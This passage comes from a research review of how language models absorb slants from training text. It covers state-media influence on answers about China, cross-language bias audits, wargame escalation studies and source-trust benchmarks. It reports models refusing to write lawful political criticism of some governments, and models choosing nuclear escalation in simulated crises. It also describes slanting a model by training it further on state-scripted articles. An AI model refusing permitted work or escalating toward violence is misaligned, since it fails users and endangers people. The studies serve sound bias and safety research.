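The slant spread to other languages. The researchers asked the model trained on scripted news the questions in eight languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became more favorable, but less so. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

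This experiment comes close to meeting the fourth test of inheritance. It shows that state-directed journalism can slant a model, but not how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from it. Llama 2 13b is small and old by current standards. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, but that model is also small. The copies were also trained on the new articles last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, advises caution for this reason.

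The effect of the scripted articles also depends on post-training. It weakened, but did not disappear, when the researchers translated the post-training instructions and answers into Chinese. Commercial models go through far more post-training, so the same articles might affect them less.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have learned from state media, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. To check this, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favorable to China. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

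The researchers extended the test to more models, using language models as judges. GPT-3.5's answers were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English in 72.6% of cases. The figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In each family, the larger model had the bigger gap between languages. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but the researchers found no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The results for China were similar with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

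The gap persists in models from 2026. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese.

A model can have a small gap without being neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 59% to 41%, because its English answers were already strongly favorable to China, with phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The researchers then compared different models in the same language, using the method described in *Cross-Model Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

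### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark. They chose countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, because the country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

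The less free a country's press, the more favorable the models' answers about its government tended to be in the national language compared with English. Where the press was freest, two models showed almost no difference between the languages, and the other two were somewhat less favorable in the national language. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It did not appear in answers about the United States and China, so the models were not just more positive in some languages. The researchers found the pattern again when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5.

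This evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from other countries in wealth, in how much text their citizens put online, and in how dangerous it is to criticize the government on a personal blog. All of these could affect a model's training text even if the state never wrote an article. The gap also depends on the text in both languages. If foreign journalists write especially harshly about authoritarian governments, answers in English will be less favorable even where the local press is balanced. A comparison with Spanish helps only partly, because journalists writing in Spanish may be just as critical.

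### Favorable answers and false ones

GPT-4o and the research assistants compared answers by which put China in a better light, so their judgments measure slant rather than error. The study therefore does not fully meet the first test of inheritance, which requires independent knowledge of the truth. If Chinese text is too favorable to China and English text too critical, the comparison can't show which answer is closer to the facts.

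*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a later audit of 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The audit tested whether the chatbots would repeat ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China social media users had spread. One was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers to ordinary questions in Mandarin and 24% in English.

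The difference between the languages is modest, and with only ten claims, a different selection might have changed it a lot. Each chatbot gave 20 such answers per language, so Meta's increase from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

The errors may also come from web search rather than training, since a chatbot can find state media online whatever its model was trained on. Mistral's chatbot rejected the story about the petition in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference between the languages to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on, but their audit didn't separate the effects of search from those of training.

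The chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan but only 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, leaving Chinese state media to fill the gap. This resembles the effect of missing news about Chinese companies, except that here a government supplies its own account.

### Prompt language and the developer's country

In a comparison of languages, each language is an imperfect stand-in for a source, because text in Chinese also comes from novelists, engineers and overseas critics of the government. A model's post-training may also differ between languages. The developer's country is another possible cause of differences in a model's answers, since a Chinese company must follow Chinese rules and may choose different training text.

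In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the language used separately from the effect of the developer's country. They tested five models from Chinese companies, five from US companies and one from Europe on seven disputes between the United States and China, in English and Mandarin. Some models agree with almost any statement, so they also tested the reverse of every statement. One statement was that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to undermine stability.

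They scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US) and calculated

$$\text{net bias}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2},\qquad \text{swing}=\frac{|s_1-s_2|}{2}$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the scores for the two versions. A model that agrees with both gets +1 and −1, for a net bias of 0 and a swing of 1. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second gets +1 both times, for a net bias of 1 and no swing. This separated Mistral's model from Qwen's. Both had a swing of 0.22, but Mistral's net bias was close to 0 and Qwen's was −0.73.

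All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points. The Chinese models averaged −0.75 across both languages and the US models +0.12, a difference of 0.87. The effects of language and country of origin were almost equal, and neither changed the other much. If they added up exactly, the averages would be as follows.

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Models from US companies | +0.54 | −0.30 |
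| Models from Chinese companies | −0.33 | −1.16 |

A US model questioned in Mandarin would then be about as pro-China as a Chinese model questioned in English. This would be hard to explain if only the developer's country mattered. Guey and colleagues also repeated the test in Portuguese, which is neither country's main language. The average shift toward China was only 0.12 points, so most of the effect of Mandarin doesn't come from switching out of English.

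The gap between the US and Chinese models also varied by topic. It was 1.5 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the dollar's dominance, where both groups leaned toward China.

Lim and Röttger (2026) found something similar in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, when they asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. Overall, the prompt's language changed the balance of positive and negative texts slightly more than the developer's country did. Language had the larger effect on many issues about China, while the developer's country had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

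Their results also suggest that models are not simply more positive in Chinese. When GPT-4o-mini wrote in Chinese instead of English, the share of positive texts rose from 11% to 31% on Chinese issues, but only from 22% to 27% on US ones. The share of DeepSeek-V3's texts on US issues that were critical rose from 19% in English to 30% in Chinese.

Neither study shows why a developer's country matters. Guey and colleagues tested only one model from nearly every company, and the companies' models differ in training text, post-training and size. If Chinese companies train on more text from Chinese media, that text may therefore explain part of the country's effect. Direct instructions about what a model should say may also contribute.

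State restrictions can also affect models from US companies by a different route. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. Researchers in Australia asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. A model could learn about such laws from any accurate source, so these refusals are not evidence that it learned from state media. Two of the ten models refused none of the political requests, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

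### A blind spot or a deliberate slant?

A reporter who prints a government script may know that it is misleading, and the officials who wrote it chose the slant on purpose. This differs from a blind spot in the everyday sense, such as overlooking a Chinese manufacturer's losses by mistake. But journalists under state direction share incentives and produce text that leans in one direction. A model learns from that text in the same way whether the writers were mistaken, obedient or afraid, because it has no access to their private opinions.

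Official direction probably makes a slant easier for a model to learn. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models partly filtered out scattered errors but not a consistent false rule. Official scripts make press coverage unusually consistent, and censorship removes accounts that might have contradicted the scripts. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a great deal of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is spoken mostly in one country and is scarce in training data.

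A medical association or a health ministry could meet these conditions without intending to mislead anyone. In a smaller study, the researchers examined public health information on 41 vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggest that such institutions can influence models too, and that it again matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country.

Intent makes more difference to whether a blind spot lasts. Physicians who discover a mistake can publish a correction for later models to learn from, but journalists under censorship often can't. A government can also respond to the models by publishing more text for them to learn from. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government had tried to influence the models they studied, but they expect attempts. State media already have an advantage because they often leave their articles free to read, while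 many independent newspapers charge for access or go to court to keep their work out of training collections.

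## Foreign politics: commentators outside their field and scholars of escalation

The imaginary financial newspaper gets foreign elections wrong because few of its reporters know those countries. The example assumes that people are less reliable when they write outside their field, but the evidence for this in political forecasting is mixed.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005), Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, both inside and outside their fields. Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.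 Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

Experts forecasting in their own specialty "struggled to out-perform trespassers from other fields" and had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes past rates of change will continue (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*). But they did better than chance, and Tetlock and colleagues complain that some reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people forecast even worse than the experts.

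This complicates the newspaper example, in which regional specialists were right 90% of the time and the press 30%. If the real gap in forecasting is small, a model that learned to rely on the specialists would forecast little better. But Tetlock's outsiders were experts in other fields, and a reporter on a deadline might do worse. Political journalism also involves explanation, which the study didn't test. Explaining how a country's coalitions work, for example, requires knowledge that specialists have and outsiders may lack.

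Specialists did do better than generalists on some long-range questions. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives the accuracy of the 25-year nuclear forecasts as 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. A score of 0.97 means that, for a random pair of countries of which only one acquired the weapons, the forecasts gave that country the higher probability 97% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude.

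None of these studies measured how well the financial press judges foreign elections, wars or sovereign risk (the chance that a government won't repay its debts). The newspaper's weakness on elections is therefore an assumption, and the evidence doesn't meet the second test of inheritance, which requires a measurement of the community's error.

### Models reading the news of a war

Models may have a similar weakness. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) asked several models about the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. The war started after the models' training data ended, so they could not recall what happened. For each of 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, the models read news published before that moment, drawn from 12 outlets including Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*. They then estimated the probability of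 events such as an Iranian attempt to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The models were more reliable on economic and logistical matters than on ambiguous political ones. This could be because they learned from a press that understands markets better than politics, but the comparison rests on few questions. Of the 42 with checkable answers, only nine were about economic shocks and seven about political signals. Some of the economic questions were also easy, such as whether attacks on a refinery and an oil tanker could make oil prices volatile. Whatever one has read, it is much harder to predict whether a new leader will negotiate during a war.

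The models also interpreted the same articles differently. Just before the strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash treated reports of progress in the Geneva talks as a sign that the United States might choose diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely because the military buildup was so large. Later, Gemini gave a higher probability than the other two that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it. The other two gave more weight to Britain's lack of warships in the Gulf.

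Early on, the models predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, but they shifted toward predicting a longer war as more news arrived. The press may have made the same mistake, but the researchers did not score the predictions in the articles they collected, though they could. If the *Financial Times* and the models were wrong about the same political questions, and regional outlets were right, that would be some evidence of a shared blind spot. It still wouldn't show that the models learned it in training, because the articles were in the prompt.

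### Specialist models for different countries

Another approach is to train a separate model for each region. In *ThinkTank-ME*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 35 countries and territories, using records of political events. The models then had to fill in the missing party in a later event, such as whom a government would threaten. The researchers compared several ways of using these models.

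| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without the extra training | 15.5% |
| One specialist, chosen for each question by another model | 18.6% |
| A single model trained on all the countries | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o, without the extra training | 23.5% |
| Several chosen specialists, with votes weighted by confidence | 24.6% |

A single specialist did worse than a generalist, perhaps because each specialist had learned from much less data or because the model choosing among them often picked the wrong one. The weighted vote did best, but beat the generalist by only 1.9 points. *ForecastAgentSearch (2026)*, a later proposal for combining such models, also stresses that how useful a specialist is depends on the question, as Tetlock and colleagues found with people.

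GPT-4o beat the group of specialists on Israel and Egypt, while the group did better on Lebanon and Yemen. Li and colleagues suggest that large commercial models know more about countries with plentiful news coverage. This resembles ChatGPT's trouble with Chinese companies that the US press rarely covered, but Li and colleagues did not check their explanation by counting articles. GPT-4o also did worse than the group on Syria, which has had plenty of coverage. The experiment varied which countries the specialists learned about but not who had written about them, so it can't show whether models learn better from regional experts than from foreign correspondents.

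### Why did simulated countries escalate?

The best-known hypothesis about inheritance in foreign policy concerns experts writing within their own field. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had a language model play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model summarized the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

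The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each one as 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4, where *x* is its level. De-escalation counted as −2, posturing as 4 and a nuclear strike as 60. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. The table shows the results for the simulations that began without a conflict.

| Model | Violent actions short of nuclear strikes | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
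|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

All the models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any scenario. But the escalation score is a poor measure of violence because it adds up points for every action. GPT-4 used no violence but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, partly because it took about three times as many actions.

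Rivera and colleagues found the lack of de-escalation unusual, since people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames. They suggested that scholars of international relations mostly study how countries escalate, so models trained on their work may have become biased toward escalation. They wrote that this idea "needs to be tested in future experiments".

If Rivera and colleagues are right, the blind spot is an omission: scholars may have written too little about how crises end peacefully, even if nothing they wrote about escalation is false. Rivera and colleagues didn't count how much of the literature covers each subject, so this part of the hypothesis is also unconfirmed. Much of the research on escalation is meant to help governments avoid war, so studying escalation isn't the same as recommending it.

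The scholars may not share the models' tendency to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. If the hypothesis is correct, models have learned from what experts write about but missed the caution experts show in practice. The same may happen with scientists' sweeping claims.

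GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through post-training, chose nuclear strikes far more often than the other models. This suggests that post-training suppresses escalation rather than causing it, so pretraining text could still contribute to it. But the base model may also have understood the task poorly. If two of the 27 actions were nuclear, a model choosing at random would pick one 7.4% of the time, close to GPT-4-Base's actual rate. Its explanation for one nuclear attack, that many countries have such weapons so "Let's use it", also doesn't much resemble scholarly reasoning.

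### How much do the instructions matter?

The countries in the simulation had conflicting goals, and some wanted to change the world order, so the scenario itself may have led a model to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the simulation without an initial conflict, using a small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either the model's temperature or its instructions.

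| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

As with models' overgeneralized summaries, the drop at low temperatures is some evidence that the suspected error did not dominate the training text. The model could also choose more peaceful actions when instructed to think about them, much as programming agents write safer code when someone mentions security.

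Adding the summary of research to the prompt comes closest to testing the scholarship explanation. If reading about escalation encouraged it, the score should have risen, but it fell slightly. But the summary was only about 50 words long and gave advice on avoiding misunderstandings, such as warning that rivals may see offensive weapons as a threat. This is very different from having thousands of articles in the training text.

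Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison of models in the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models had presumably all learned from much of the same scholarship, so it can't easily explain why they differed. The cause might instead be differences in post-training, size or the rest of their training text.

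The models also tended to recommend less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. It is unclear whether this is an error. Jensen and colleagues stress that such questions often have no objectively correct answer, so the benchmark measures tendencies and does not meet the first test of inheritance. The difference might also reflect history, since the United States has often intervened abroad.

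### Nuclear crises in 2026

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced a model's choice with a more severe one.

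In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use in battle. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when it faced a deadline. In its four games without one, it usually held back, typically went no further than nuclear posturing, and lost every time. In its eight games with a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike, and it won six. The model and its training text were the same, so the change must have come from the scenario. The deadline may not have been the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises.

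Payne offers several explanations but tests none of them. GPT-5.2's restraint may come from post-training that rewards harmless answers, and a deadline may be enough to overcome it. The models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons may come from Cold War writing that treated them as usable. Models may also lack the fear that makes people hesitate.

The second explanation is close to Rivera and colleagues' hypothesis, but it concerns what strategists recommended rather than what scholars neglected. The models showed some sign of having learned from this literature. Gemini referred to the "rationality of irrationality", an idea associated with the strategist Thomas Schelling, and Claude described a "security dilemma", in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for preparations to attack. But the game itself may have led the models to reason like Cold War strategists, because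 its scenarios were loosely based on the Cold War and Payne adapted its list of options from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder".

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), found much less nuclear use when models answered single questions. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, about 151 scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

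Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from counting games instead of answers. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for how a risk accumulates over repeated chances:

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

Here *f* is the risk each time and *n* is the number of times. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of the games would include at least one. That is half of the 95% Payne found, so other differences, such as facing an opponent who also escalates, must account for the rest.

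Answers to the single questions also differed by the country being advised, which is hard to attribute to scholarship in general. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An answer that takes such policies into account is not necessarily mistaken.

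When the prompt also said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often. The increase was about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, and the other five models showed no significant change. Models gave the same answer to all five repetitions of a question only 43% of the time, so a single simulated crisis reveals little about a model.

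The available options also affected the results. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time when they had only two choices. But when the eight models could reject both choices in a small sample, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. A model can therefore look more hostile than it is if the options leave out the compromise it would have proposed.

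The clearest problem for the scholarship explanation is how the models answered when asked whether a country should try to acquire nuclear weapons. Scholars have written a great deal about why countries seek them. If models recommended whatever a field studies most, they should often have recommended seeking nuclear weapons, but all eight advised against it at least 99% of the time. Perhaps models learn more from what scholars recommend than from what they study, or perhaps post-training taught them to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

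One finding does suggest that training text has an influence. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. We would expect this if Japanese writing is more opposed to using nuclear weapons, but comparing languages has the same limits here as it did with Chinese and English. Jensen and colleagues say their own benchmark can't separate the effects of training data from those of post-training either.

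### Adding or removing the scholarship

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by changing a model's training data and running the same crises again. They could use continued pretraining, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese newspaper articles. One copy of an open model would be trained on scholarship on escalation, another on an equal amount of scholarship on negotiation and crises that ended peacefully, and a third on political research unrelated to war. All three would then get the same post-training.

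If Rivera and colleagues are right, the first copy should escalate more than the second. If both escalated more than the third, training on text about international crises of any kind would be the more likely cause. If all three behaved alike, the scenario or post-training would be a better explanation, although there might also have been too little added text to matter. Because the answers vary widely, the researchers would need to repeat each crisis many times. They would also need to include enough peaceful options to make restraint a real choice.

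Removing the scholarship on escalation from the training data would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the amount normally included makes a difference. It would also be more expensive, since researchers would have to train two models from scratch, one without the scholarship, and replace the missing text with text of similar length and difficulty. They would also have to find the many textbooks, news articles and websites that repeat the same ideas. Even then, the model could learn about escalation from thrillers and military history, so a small effect would not rule out an influence from other kinds of writing.

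Researchers should give the same scenarios to scholars of international relations to see whether the profession has the tendency. If the scholars chose negotiation where the models chose threats, the models could not simply be copying their judgment. The experiment with added text would then show whether what the scholars choose to write about was enough to produce the difference.

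## Measuring reliability by subject and by source

Suppose a financial newspaper is right about company earnings 90% of the time and about foreign elections 55% of the time, while a regional specialist is right about earnings 60% of the time and about elections 85% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, both score 72.5%. That overall score gives a reader no reason to prefer either source, but a reader who knew the scores for each subject would trust the newspaper on earnings and the specialist on elections, and would be right 87.5% of the time.

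The score on a single subject is a source's *domain-conditional reliability*. An overall score is a weighted average of such scores:

$$R_c=\sum_s w_s\, r_{c,s}$$

Here *r<sub>c,s</sub>* is how often source *c* is right on subject *s*, and *w<sub>s</sub>* is the subject's share of the test. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of subjects the test's author chose. If 80% of the questions were about earnings, the newspaper would score 83% and the specialist 65%, although neither's accuracy on any subject had changed.

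Separate scores for each subject are most useful when sources disagree. Suppose the newspaper and the specialist give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about an election. Assume also that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and that the two sources err independently. The chance that the specialist is right and the newspaper wrong is 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.383, and the chance of the reverse is 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.083. The specialist is therefore right in 82% of these disagreements. By the same calculation, the newspaper is right in 86% of their disagreements about earnings. If each source had only a single rating of 72.5%, both figures would be 50%.

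Ratings of news outlets usually consist of one overall label. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared the models' ratings with those of the rating company NewsGuard. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. Neither NewsGuard nor the models rated sites by subject, so the comparison can't show whether a model can distinguish the subjects a newspaper covers well from those it covers poorly.

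### Do models trust the more reliable outlet?

A model might know which outlets are reliable and still not use that knowledge. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* with a benchmark they built, called Learn2Discern. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. Then they told it what answer a certain news site gave and asked, "What do you think now?" They made up the site's answer by multiplying the true one by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites included reliable and unreliable ones at three levels of popularity. They ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

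They based their main measures on two quantities:

$$\Delta=|P_1-P_2|,\qquad I=|P_1-T|-|C-T|$$

*P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the model's first and second answers, *T* is the truth and *C* is the site's claim. Δ is how far the model's answer moved, and *I* is how much closer to the truth the claim was than the model's first answer. If the truth is 30 and the model first says 40, a claim of 30 has an *I* of 10, while a claim of 60 has an *I* of 10 − 30 = −20. *Source discernment* is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability rating, and *truth discernment* is the rank correlation between Δ and *I*. Both run from −1 to 1. A model that ignored reliability would score 0 on source discernment, and one that ignored truth would score 0 on truth discernment. A third measure, *correct defense*, is how often a model keeps a correct answer after reading a false claim.

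Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, and correct defense ranged from 53% to 92%. Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment and correct defense but not on source discernment. Overall, the size of a model's change correlated only weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03).

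These correlations may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because the researchers measured changes in the units of each question, and an answer about national income can move much further than one about class sizes. To avoid this problem, they also compared trials with the same question and multiplier. In those comparisons, the models made the larger change for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Counting ties as half pulls this figure toward 50%, since models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of all trials.

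Results from one prompt help to explain the failure. It included instructions to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change the answer more for a more reliable site. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual ratings, and their changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. So the models partly misjudged the sites and partly failed to act on their judgments. Source discernment was higher with this prompt, but still only 0.089.

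Models kept more of their correct answers when the prompt required them to first assess whether the original answer was right. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment. Instructing them to weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, improved source discernment but led them to abandon more correct answers.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a source's credibility may depend on the claim, as Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about movies. They say that no large-scale ratings account for this, so they used only news sites, which cover many subjects. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as the financial newspaper shows. A news site's general reputation is also little evidence of whether it would correctly report how many teachers Angola had in 1984, so ignoring that reputation wasn't necessarily an error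 on a model's part.

The study also found that models made better use of outside claims on question sets where their first answers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.58). If this holds for professional subjects, giving a model more sources will help least in the subjects where its answers are least accurate.

### When the label outweighs the article

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating what the less credible source had said could reverse this preference. This suggests that blind spots will be hard to correct, because an error that most of a profession shares will appear many times in search results. Schuster also proposes a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

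In another experiment, an outlet's name influenced models more than its articles did. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 events. The articles came from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would choose a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

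The experiment did not measure whether the preferred outlets are more reliable than the others, so we can't tell whether preferring them is a mistake. It would be reasonable to prefer a reliable source when two articles look equally convincing. But a model that trusts an outlet regardless of what the article says will also accept that outlet's bad reporting.

Some of the preferences depended on the subject. Khan and colleagues gave models research papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the one labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. The subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

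Knowing when to trust a medical journal is much easier than knowing when to trust a newspaper, because the journal's specialty is in its name and it seldom publishes papers on subjects like computer vision. A financial newspaper publishes plenty of articles on elections, and readers can't tell from its name how reliable those articles are. A model would need to know how often they had been right to decide when to trust them.

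Khan and colleagues don't know where the preferences come from. In ten collections of training text, they counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the models' rankings, since Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Post-training probably plays a part, because a version of Llama trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had very different preferences from Llama's ordinary chat version, although both came from the same pretrained model.

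### How far does a good record carry over?

A reader who has no ratings can still judge sources by their past accuracy. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether models do this, and whether they limit their trust to subjects on which a source has been accurate. In an invented village called Harrow, two men, Oren and Teo, predict the state of the river each week. The prompt lists 20 weeks of their predictions and what happened. One man was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, and Guan varied which man had the better record.

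One of the men then explains something that happened in the village. There were eight such events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, the summer fever starts in the goat pens, or the spirits of the burial ground send it. The model rates the chance that the explanation is true from 0 to 100. Guan measured the effect of a better record by the *source contrast*:

$$D=C_{\text{strong}}-C_{\text{weak}}$$

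*C*<sub>strong</sub> is the rating when the more accurate man gives the explanation, and *C*<sub>weak</sub> is the rating when the other man gives the same explanation. Guan also measured *D* for new predictions about the river and for other claims about it, such as the claim that the ford used to be deeper.

For a new yes-or-no prediction that seemed equally likely either way, a reader who took the records at face value would give the first man's answer a 90% chance of being right and the second man's 50%, so *D* would be 40.

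| Model | New river predictions | Other claims about the river | Natural explanations | Spiritual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
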